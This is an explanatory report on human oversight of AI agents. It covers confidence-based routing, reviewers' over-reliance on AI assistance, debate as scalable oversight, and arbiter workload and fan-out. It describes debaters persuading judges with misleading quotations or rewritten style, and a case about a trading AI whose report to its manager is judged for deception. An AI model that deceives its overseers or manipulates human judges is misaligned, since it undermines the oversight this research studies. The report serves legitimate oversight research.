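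Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and other settings, even the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of people alone or the AI alone. This comparison is demanding because a company would not know in advance which would do better on a new task. When the researchers pooled all the test items, choosing the more confident answer between Sonnet's and the people's gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The same rule raised Gemini's score from 64.9% to 65.7%. These gains of about one point are not far below the 1.6 points in the fact-checking study, but a perfect router would have gained 12 or 13 points.

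The main problem was that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance would give 50%. Agreement among the three people was less reliable, at 64%.

Models were also confidently wrong on some of the cases where people could have helped most. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 unsafe household tasks that people got right, and the router kept Sonnet's answer each time. Three routing methods each missed about 59% of the available corrections on the datasets about robots, deception and sabotage, but only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets. Changing the router would therefore have left many of the same safety errors.

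Escalating more cases did not solve this. One router for Sonnet sent people 83 more questions than picking the more confident source did, and the three people had given three different answers to each of those 83. Their answers corrected 17 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 16 new ones.

The type of mistake sometimes made it clearer whether people or Sonnet were likely to be right. Many cultural questions asked which of several statements were true, and usually only one was. Among the questions that only people or only Sonnet got right, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, it was right 133 times and people 20 times. In another set of cases, about an AI that trades shares, Sonnet wrongly marked 31 of the AI's honest reports as deceptive when people had judged them correctly, and the reverse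 happened twice.

A company could turn such patterns into routing rules, but Shi and colleagues found them only after seeing the results. They also tested a router in which GPT-5.4-mini followed written rules drawn from an earlier study to choose between itself and people. On average, the router did no better than the AI alone. Patterns from one set of tasks may not carry over to another, so a company would have to test its rules on new cases.

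### When assistance removes the corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each and no confidence scores. In the second, Gemini divided the question into steps, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the steps, but people got different questions right. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its list. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw the steps. People became more accurate on questions the models had answered correctly, which a router has less reason to send to people.

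The number of Sonnet's errors that people could correct fell from 127 to about 71 per 1,000 items. A company that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would hardly notice that they had lost almost half their value as a check on the model.

One case about the trading AI shows how this can happen. The AI bought shares after repeated tips from an insider, then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager but said it had not acted on them directly. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, because it disclosed the tips. All three people who worked without assistance agreed. The three who saw Sonnet's list, which argued for both answers, all called the report deceptive, though with less confidence than the unassisted people. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to escalate the case. Escalation would therefore have corrected the error if the arbiter had worked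 without assistance, but not if the arbiter had seen the list.

Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96% of the steps itself. In most sessions, people could only review what Gemini had written.

These comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the change. The judgements came from separate studies, and the records do not show that people were assigned to the studies at random. The two kinds of assistance also used different models, so the effects of the assistance cannot be separated from those of the models. But corrections fell by a large amount with both kinds, which matches the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found when they showed people the AI's verdict.

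### Why did one study find a benefit and the other almost none?

Part of the difference is in the confidence signal. The fact-checking router used about 33 runs of a model that the team had trained for that one job, and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. The later study used general-purpose models, with at most five answers to compare, on eight very different tasks. It also tested its routers more strictly, on items that had not been used to set the thresholds.

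The cases were different too. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right about most sentences and unsure mostly about a small group, so the router didn't have to send the rest to people. Shi's team chose tasks on which models make many mistakes, including confident ones. A person can also check a doubtful fact on the web, but can't look up whether an AI meant to deceive its manager.

The two studies also tested different kinds of help. In the first, the assistance that worked gave people quotations and let them draw their own conclusions, while the second study gave people possible answers or partly completed work. Giving people only evidence might have preserved more of the corrections in the second study, but nobody has yet tested this on its tasks.

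A company can test whether human arbitration would improve its decisions before it starts escalating cases. It needs a sample of cases with known answers, including some on which the AI is confident, and people to judge them without seeing the AI's answers. It can then count the opportunity and the risk among the cases its router would escalate. If the risk is larger, the arbiters will make the results worse unless they become more accurate or the router chooses different cases.

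### Disputes in data extraction

In both experiments, most routers used confidence to decide which cases to send to people. Researchers doing systematic reviews have started to use disagreement between different models instead. After selecting the relevant papers, they copy details such as the number of patients and the length of follow-up into a table. Usually two people do this independently, and then they or a third person resolve the differences. Two models can replace the first two people.

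In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fill in 48 fields for each of eight papers about repeat knee surgery in young patients, or 384 fields in total. The paper counts 342 fields (89.1%) as agreements, which would leave 42 (11%) for a person to decide. Both models were fully right on 315 of the agreed fields, or about 92%. The other agreed answers were incomplete, such as an average given without its range.

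According to the paper's abstract, at least one model was fully right on 95.1% of the fields, but the detailed counts add up to 339 fields, or 88.3%. The share of fields where at least one model was fully right is the best result an arbiter could achieve by choosing between the two answers. GPT-5.2 was fully right on 328 fields, so even a perfect choice in every dispute would have added only 11.

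Most of the faults were in fields where the two models did equally badly. Both answers were partly right in 28 fields and both were wrong in 15. The paper does not report how many of those 15 were shared errors and how many were disputes in which neither answer was right.

*How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which compared four models' answers on 22 details from each of 91 papers about AI and brain scans. The models were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and they answered in February 2026. The table shows how often the leading answer was right, first when it had to match the expert's wording and then when it only had to match the meaning.

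| Vote | Items | Same wording | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| 3–1 | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| 2–1–1 | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

The other 433 items had no leading answer. If people reviewed every item without a unanimous answer, they would receive 54% of the items, and 43 wrong answers would still get through.

Many of the disputes were probably about wording. All four models gave different answers on 345 items, but at least one answer had the right meaning in 96.2% of these cases. Across all disputed items, the figures imply that an individual model's answer had the right meaning about 71% of the time. Two or more models must therefore often have been right in different words. A router that compared meanings could settle some of these cases without a person, but it might miss real differences.

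The difficulty of the detail mattered as much as whether the models agreed. Unanimous answers matched the expert's wording 96.6% of the time for simple details, 73.2% for moderately difficult ones and 38.1% for the most difficult. The last figure is based on only 21 items, because the models rarely agreed on difficult details. Sanlier and colleagues therefore recommend automating only the simple details and leaving the difficult ones to people.

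They also estimated that human effort would fall by 59% if people gave 3–1 votes a quick check and fully reviewed every item with less agreement. This assumes that a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review. If it took half as long, the saving would be 54%. Both figures are calculations, not measurements of people at work, and assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

### Arbiters who correct the answer key

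In some projects, one party to the dispute is a person. *QuanReview* (2026) describes a tool that compares a person's notes on the quantities in a text with a model's. Each record has several fields, including the amount and its unit. The tool automatically accepted the 23.6% of records on which both versions agreed. Reviewers settled the other 3,150, combining parts of both versions in 82.7% of them and accepting the model's version unchanged in fewer than 1%.

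In most of these disputes, an arbiter who could only choose a winner would have had to accept a record with at least one field they thought was wrong. Settling each field separately avoids that, and it gives the company a more useful log of mistakes by showing which parts of each version the reviewer rejected. *QuanReview* measured how the reviewers decided, but not whether their decisions were right.

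Researchers also use arbitration to check the human labels used to score models. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for false statements in AI-written text. They agreed on 91.5% of items in one dataset and 94.0% in another. Two authors reviewed up to 100 cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. They judged the cases separately, then discussed them with access to the labels and the models' answers.

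Having people review only the cases where the models disagree with the original label can correct mistakes in the labels, but it misses errors that the models and the label share. Discrepant analysis in medicine has the same problem. The corrected scores may therefore make the models look better than they are.

*Beyond human gold standards*, from November 2025, describes a similar check for medical abstracts. Two people had classified the abstracts, and a third had settled their disagreements. When more than four models agreed on a different answer, a fourth person reviewed the case and could read the models' justifications. Given the fact-checking results, that access is a reason for caution, because people who see an AI's reasoning and verdict tend to follow the AI even when it is wrong. The reviewer could avoid some of that influence by making a first decision from the abstract alone.

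### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening programmes used human arbitration long before AI. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements about whether to call the woman back for more tests. If an AI system replaces one of the radiologists, the arbiter has to settle disagreements between the remaining radiologist and the AI.

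The arbiter can then make two kinds of mistake, and one is much easier to discover than the other. If the arbiter sides with the AI and recalls a healthy woman, further tests will usually reveal the mistake. If the arbiter overrules a correct AI finding, the woman doesn't get those tests, and her cancer may go undetected until she develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

In the short term, the programme's records will therefore contain the AI's false alarms but few of the cancers it found and the arbiter dismissed. An arbiter who learns from these records may come to trust the AI less than its accuracy warrants and dismiss more of its correct findings. To count the dismissed cancers, the programme has to keep every AI finding that an arbiter overruled and compare it with later cancer diagnoses.

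## Does hearing the agents argue help the person decide?

When Jain and colleagues showed people an AI's reasoning and verdict without an opposing argument, people tended to follow the AI even when it was wrong. In a debate, two AI models defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a person who knows less about the question than the models do picks the winner. An arbiter who uses debate hears each agent's case as well as its answer.

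### The argument for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having AI models debate questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, but some answers have flaws too subtle for them to notice. The paper argues that a second model could point out these flaws, and that if its criticism is misleading, the first model can expose that in turn.

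The next premise is that each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, because one wins only if the other loses. The central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, so the opponent can refute it with a single fact that does not fit. If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy, and models trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

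The last premise is that a short debate can settle a complicated question. In an example from the paper, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali as a user's holiday destination. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each picks the one point most likely to win, so neither lists every beach and hotel. The debate ends when it reaches a statement that the person can judge and neither debater can overturn.

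Suppose two expense agents, Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts. Alice states her total and a subtotal for each half. If her total is wrong but her addition is right, at least one subtotal must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal and Alice splits it again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt, which the arbiter can read. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They prove that perfect debaters and a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

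We can infer little from the proof about ordinary people and models, because it assumes that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an open question whether people judge well enough. They also proposed debate as a way to train models, but the agents in a typical dispute have never been trained to debate.

### One debate, round by round

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters read a science fiction story that the judge could not see. For example, the question might be why a pilot changed course for a small moon. One debater has to argue that she was short of fuel, and the other argues for the right answer, that she had seen her brother's distress signal. The judge starts by giving each answer a 50% probability.

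Both debaters write opening statements at the same time. Each statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marks as genuine. The fuel debater quotes a line in which the gauge is almost empty, and the signal debater quotes one about a light on the moon. The judge now gives the fuel answer a 60% probability and asks when the pilot looked at the gauge.

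In the next round, the fuel debater avoids the question. The signal debater quotes an earlier sentence showing that the pilot changed course before she checked the gauge. The fuel debater's quotation was genuine but misleading, and the judge might never have known this without an opponent who had read the story. The judge moves to 90% for the signal and ends the debate.

Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

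score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gives the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds requested. This judge scores −0.20. Stopping after the opening statements, with only 40% on the right answer, would have scored −1.32. The rule rewards judges for asking for another round when they expect to learn something, but not for prolonging the debate indefinitely.

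### The first positive results

Most of the debaters in that experiment were people, including members of New York University's debate team. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, so debate did not help. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and often repeated itself.

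Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with GPT-4-Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The human judges, who had passed a training phase, were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89% on a similar set of questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

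Both comparisons favour debate because they set it against weak alternatives. One alternative was a single adviser who defended the wrong answer half the time, which few companies would accept. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, however, that a person who decides whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. In the other comparison, the judges who scored 60% had no evidence, while an arbiter can usually look at the receipt. Neither experiment tested whether the quotations would have helped as much without the arguments. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did best with evidence alone, so the arguments may have added little.

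### Judges who already have an opinion

Arbiters often already have a view about a dispute, whereas people judging an unfamiliar story rarely do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o served as the debaters and advisers, with access to reference sources.

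In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the safety of mirror life. Each of the 507 participants took part in one session, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges were right before and after hearing the arguments.

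| Judges | Before one adviser | After one adviser | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In both experiments, judges improved after a debate. A single adviser did the most harm to people with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser and 8.6% of debates.

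Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The increase was statistically significant, but 53 is not clearly better than guessing. Under the cost rule, the company in the expense example should send no two-answer disputes to an arbiter who is right only 57.6% of the time. Arbiters in a company would probably do better, since employers would rarely select them for holding false beliefs.

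Unlike those two experiments, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person who hears both sides does better than simply accepting the model's answer. It gave 192 non-experts questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. GPT-3.5 was right on 75% of the questions. People who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The arguments did help on the questions the model got wrong.

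That result seems to contradict Shi and colleagues' finding that participants corrected fewer of Claude Sonnet's errors after reading its arguments for several answers. But their comparison group had no help, while everyone in Recchia and colleagues' experiment talked to the model. Reading both sides may limit the harm of listening to one model but leave people no better at deciding than they would be on their own.

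### When the judge is another AI

Many debate experiments use AI judges because they are cheaper, but their results are a poor guide to how well people will judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before judges ranging from the weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When nothing was hidden, as in mathematics, debate had little or no benefit over letting the judge answer alone.

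Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer one explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic puzzles, with one model proposing an answer and a critic agreeing or objecting. In three pairs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, adding the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Those critics were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked their objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the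 judge, and the judge did less checking after reading the critic's opinion.

### Can a false argument win?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could still judge a debate accurately if the debaters were better at persuasion and deception than the people judging them. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether style alone could sway a verdict. Two models debated which suspect was guilty in a detective story that the judge had not read. The researchers rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, to be longer, use more jargon, lean on an early impression or contain logical fallacies.

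Across 369 judges, rewriting one side of a debate moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average rewrite would probably have had less effect. Only 30% of the judges who read a rewritten debate could tell which side had been changed, and those who could were less likely to choose that side.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so some of this difference may come from the stories. A company can guard against order effects by showing half its arbiters one order and half the other.

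Khan and colleagues found that making both debaters more persuasive increased the accuracy of AI judges, because it helped the side with the right answer more. By contrast, making a single adviser more persuasive reduced accuracy. Debate is riskier when one debater is much more skilled, since that debater may tell lies its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues therefore recommend using the same model for both sides. If agents from two companies disagree, the system could have one model argue both answers instead of asking each agent to defend its own.

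### When neither answer is right

In most of these experiments, one debater always had the right answer, but in real disputes both agents may be wrong. If both misread a receipt, an arbiter who has to name a winner will approve a wrong amount, even if the debate reveals both errors.

Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by showing that the question cannot be settled. Elasky and colleagues' format also avoids forcing the judge to choose between two answers, because the judge decides whether one proposed answer is right and can reject it without accepting another. An arbiter could judge each agent's answer in turn the same way, and ask for a new one if they reject both.

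Disputes about values raise a different difficulty, because a debater cannot refute a preference. When two agents disagree about how frank a letter on a product fault should be, correcting a false claim about how many products are faulty may not settle the dispute. Debate can still supply relevant facts. In the holiday example, it supplied the fact about the passport, but only the user could say whether Bali was more appealing than Alaska.

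Michael and colleagues warn that on such questions debaters might persuade the judge to see the issue in a way that goes against the judge's own interests. They suggest letting debaters ask about the judge's goals before committing to an answer. Without an answer key, researchers cannot easily tell whether a debate informed or manipulated the judge.

### Judges who cannot follow the argument

In the hidden-story experiments, judges lacked information but could understand any quotation they saw. A specialist dispute may be harder to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine two models arguing over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow their disagreement to one small logical step, which the judge might be able to check without knowing what all the terms mean. They doubt that people could do this reliably, and they note that some conclusions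 rest on many weak pieces of evidence, so no single step decides them.

Training and simple rules can prevent some mistakes. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks training judges and refining the method before the final test. Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 33%, including some of the same debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides. Requiring one more round in those cases would give the opponent a chance to reply.

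Verified quotations are probably the most important safeguard, because without them a debater can invent a story the judge cannot check. Khan and colleagues' software compared each quotation with the original text and told judges to trust only exact matches. For other disputes, the equivalent might be a booking record or the output of a test that both debaters can run. Verification shows only that a passage exists, so the opponent still has to point out what the passage leaves out.

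In the original theory of debate, an honest debater might need an impossibly large amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that uses far more. This makes honest debate more practical for the models, but does not show that people will judge it well.

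The evidence for using several judges is more direct. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Having the judges discuss the debate before giving a final verdict did not improve accuracy further. A panel also multiplies the total reading time.

### How long does a debate take to read?

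Debate adds roughly two to four minutes of reading per case, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute. Two short answers shown side by side might contain 40 words, which take about ten seconds to read. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater three turns of 100 words, or 600 words in all, which would take two and a half minutes. Khan and colleagues' limit of 900 words would take nearly four.

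Judging takes longer when the person thinks and asks questions. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges questioned the debaters and explained their verdicts, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

If the arbiter's time costs $30 an hour, reading 900 words of debate adds about $1.80 to the cost of a case. When a wrong decision costs $20, the debate has to raise the arbiter's accuracy by nine points to pay for itself. Khan and colleagues found a 28-point gain over showing the arbiter only the answers, which would easily be enough, but an arbiter who can already see the evidence may gain much less. An 11-minute session costs $5.50. With the gain of about seven points that Rahman and colleagues found, it would be worthwhile only if an error cost at least $80.

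In theory, the arbiter could read much less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a single faulty step. The judge checks only that step, which for a calculation with s steps means inspecting at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the record, or about 23 bits for a million steps. A person would need more context than that to understand the disputed step, and many disputes do not break down into steps.

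Dropping the rebuttals is a simpler way to save time. Elasky and colleagues' AI judges got almost all the benefit from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, an arbiter could read just one 150-word critique with each disputed answer, which would add less than a minute and a half for two answers. But Michael and colleagues' judges made some of their mistakes by stopping after the first round, so a company should test the shorter format on its own arbiters first.

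## How many disputes can one person settle?

The time that disputes take up in a day is easy to estimate:

oversight load = cases per day × escalation rate × minutes per case

Suppose the two expense agents with correlated errors, which disagreed on 72 of 1,000 claims, process 1,000 claims a day. If the arbiter needs six minutes for each dispute, settling all 72 takes 432 minutes, or 7.2 hours, which one person can just fit into an eight-hour day. Agents with independent errors would disagree on 180 claims, which would take 18 hours, so the company would need more than two full-time arbiters.

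Small additions can push the arbiter's workload over the limit. If the company audits 200 agreed claims a month, the arbiter has about ten more claims to check each day, and the total rises to 8.2 hours. If the arbiter also reads 900 words of debate about each dispute, which takes nearly four minutes, the disputes alone take 11.7 hours.

Systems that are almost equally accurate can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the READY evaluation, where two systems working alone differed in accuracy by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. With 1,000 cases a day and six minutes per review, the difference would be 9.6 hours of work a day, so a company that compared the systems on accuracy alone could need an extra member of staff.

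### How long does a dispute wait?

An arbiter with 7.2 hours of work in an eight-hour day has some time to spare, but disputes can still wait a long time, because they do not arrive at regular intervals. The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time from the arrival of a dispute to its decision:

mean time to a decision = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of disputes the arbiter can decide in an hour and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. At six minutes per dispute, μ is 10.

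| Disputes arriving per hour | Share of the arbiter's time | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

The 72 daily disputes arrive at a rate of nine an hour. At that rate, the average dispute takes an hour to settle, including six minutes of review, and about nine disputes are open at any time. If the rate rose to 9.5 an hour, the average time to settle a dispute would double to two hours.

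If the company doubles the agents' output, 18 disputes arrive every hour and the arbiter still decides ten. The formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing. It reaches 64 disputes by the end of the first day and 320 by the end of a five-day week, which is four days of work for the arbiter. A second arbiter would solve the problem. If the two take disputes from a single queue, the average time to a decision is about 32 minutes. If each has a separate queue with half the disputes, the average stays at an hour, because one arbiter may have nothing to do while the other has several disputes waiting.

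The formula assumes that disputes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one arbiter takes them in order without a break, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time to a decision at nine disputes an hour would fall from an hour to 33 minutes. The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue this busy takes several working days to reach, so an arbiter who starts with no backlog will have shorter delays at first. But an hour of meetings would cut the arbiter's capacity to 70 disputes a day, fewer than the 72 that arrive.

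Delays grow when disputes arrive in bursts, even if the daily total stays the same. Disputes between agents may well arrive this way, because one unclear rule or faulty tool can cause disagreement on many claims at once. If disputes arrive in groups of five but still average nine an hour, the mean time to a decision rises from one hour to three. If the agents work overnight and all 72 disputes are waiting at nine in the morning, the arbiter still has 7.2 hours of work, but the average decision comes 3 hours and 39 minutes later.

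### Which dispute should come first?

How much a delay matters depends on what the agents can do in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, but an agent in this position could often continue with parts of the job that do not depend on the answer.

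In the paper's mathematical model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each unfinished task adds a penalty every period, and the penalty is larger for urgent tasks. If all the agents have run out of other work and only the person can help, the person should answer the most urgent question first. Otherwise the best order is harder to find. For example, an agent with an hour of other work left can wait behind a less urgent agent that has already stopped, if the queue is short enough for the person to get back to it within the hour. The paper proves that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always give the best order.

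Its method calculates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, and uses these figures to decide who asks and who gets an answer. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules. The method also had the lowest average cost in a test with AI agents doing procurement work in OpenAI's Codex. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right, so the lower costs come only from better timing.

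In the model, an agent with more independent work can also benefit from asking sooner, because it can keep working while the person answers. Asking sooner saves the agent time, but the person may get a question that the agent would otherwise have answered by searching its records. The agent can make this less of a problem by continuing to search and withdrawing the question if it finds the answer.

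### Fan-out

Robotics researchers approached the problem from the other direction, asking how many machines one person can keep busy. They call this number fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work while the operator ignores it. The interaction time is how long the operator then spends giving it new instructions. A common form of the fan-out formula is

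fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent works alone for 24 minutes and then needs six minutes of a person's time, fan-out is 24/6 + 1 = 5. With perfect timing, the person spends six minutes on each of five agents and returns to the first after 30 minutes, just as it needs help again.

The added one counts the agent that the person is dealing with. Olsen and Wood explain in *Fan-out* (2004) that this agent counts as active only if it keeps working during the interaction. A car keeps moving while the driver steers, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. An agent in a dispute usually stops too, so the person in the example supervises five agents but only four are working at any moment.

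In practice the timing is imperfect, so sometimes several agents need help at once and sometimes none do. If the working and interaction times vary at random around 24 and six minutes, as in the queue model, only 3.2 of the five agents will be working on average. An agent that stops will wait about seven and a half minutes for the person, even though the person is idle a fifth of the time.

Switching between agents lowers the figure further. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. If the arbiter needs two extra minutes to recall what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to eight minutes and fan-out falls to 24/8 + 1 = 4. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has more robots to check and more situations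 to remember.

Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting simulated robots run until they reached a goal or stopped making progress, but this overestimated how long people would leave them alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for trouble, and gave only short tasks to robots they did not trust. So Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long each robot was active between commands. An arbiter who does not trust an agent will likewise check it more often than necessary and have less time for the others.

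Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, studied how a robot's autonomy and its interface's design together determine how much free time an operator has for other robots. Better robot planning can increase that time, but not always by much. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for search-and-rescue robots that could plan and 1.66 for those that could not. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users plateaued at about eight simulated robots, with diminishing returns beyond that.

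Supervising more robots can also reduce the quality of their work. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they moved objects in cluttered spaces. Guiding the robots one at a time through 20 scenes could take the person up to 100 minutes, compared with 25 minutes in groups of four. But planning took slightly longer in groups, and the robots succeeded less often. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. One possible reason, based on the queue formula, is that delays grow steeply as operators' spare time runs out.

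Fan-out assumes that the robots work independently. Agents on a shared task often depend on one another, so one unresolved dispute can stop several of them.

### How many coding agents do people run?

For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding agents at once, most often with Copilot or Claude Code. Eight typically ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. If three sessions kept a developer fully occupied, each agent would work alone for about twice as long as the developer spent on it, but the interviews did not measure this. Long and colleagues recruited experienced users, so most developers may well run fewer sessions.

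Developers running even a few sessions sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, or forgot which session was working on which feature. Long and colleagues built a planning tool and a dashboard, and 16 developers tried short coding tasks with and without them. With the tools, developers completed work 63% faster and supervised an average of one more agent at the busiest point, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tools seem to have reduced the time spent on monitoring and switching, but they did not make it noticeably easier to judge the agents' work, which an arbiter also has to do.

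Much of that judgement depends on reading, and agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. One person could not read everything written by even a single agent that wrote continuously.

Making agents more autonomous may raise fan-out less than the formula suggests. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that by August 2025 Claude Code was taking about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10. If this doubled the neglect time in the example to 48 minutes, fan-out would rise from five to nine. But if the person also had twice as much work to check at each stop, interaction time would double to 12 minutes and fan-out would stay at five.

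*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six times as many hours as employees. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for the agents' output. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a *Fortune* article about the October report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input.

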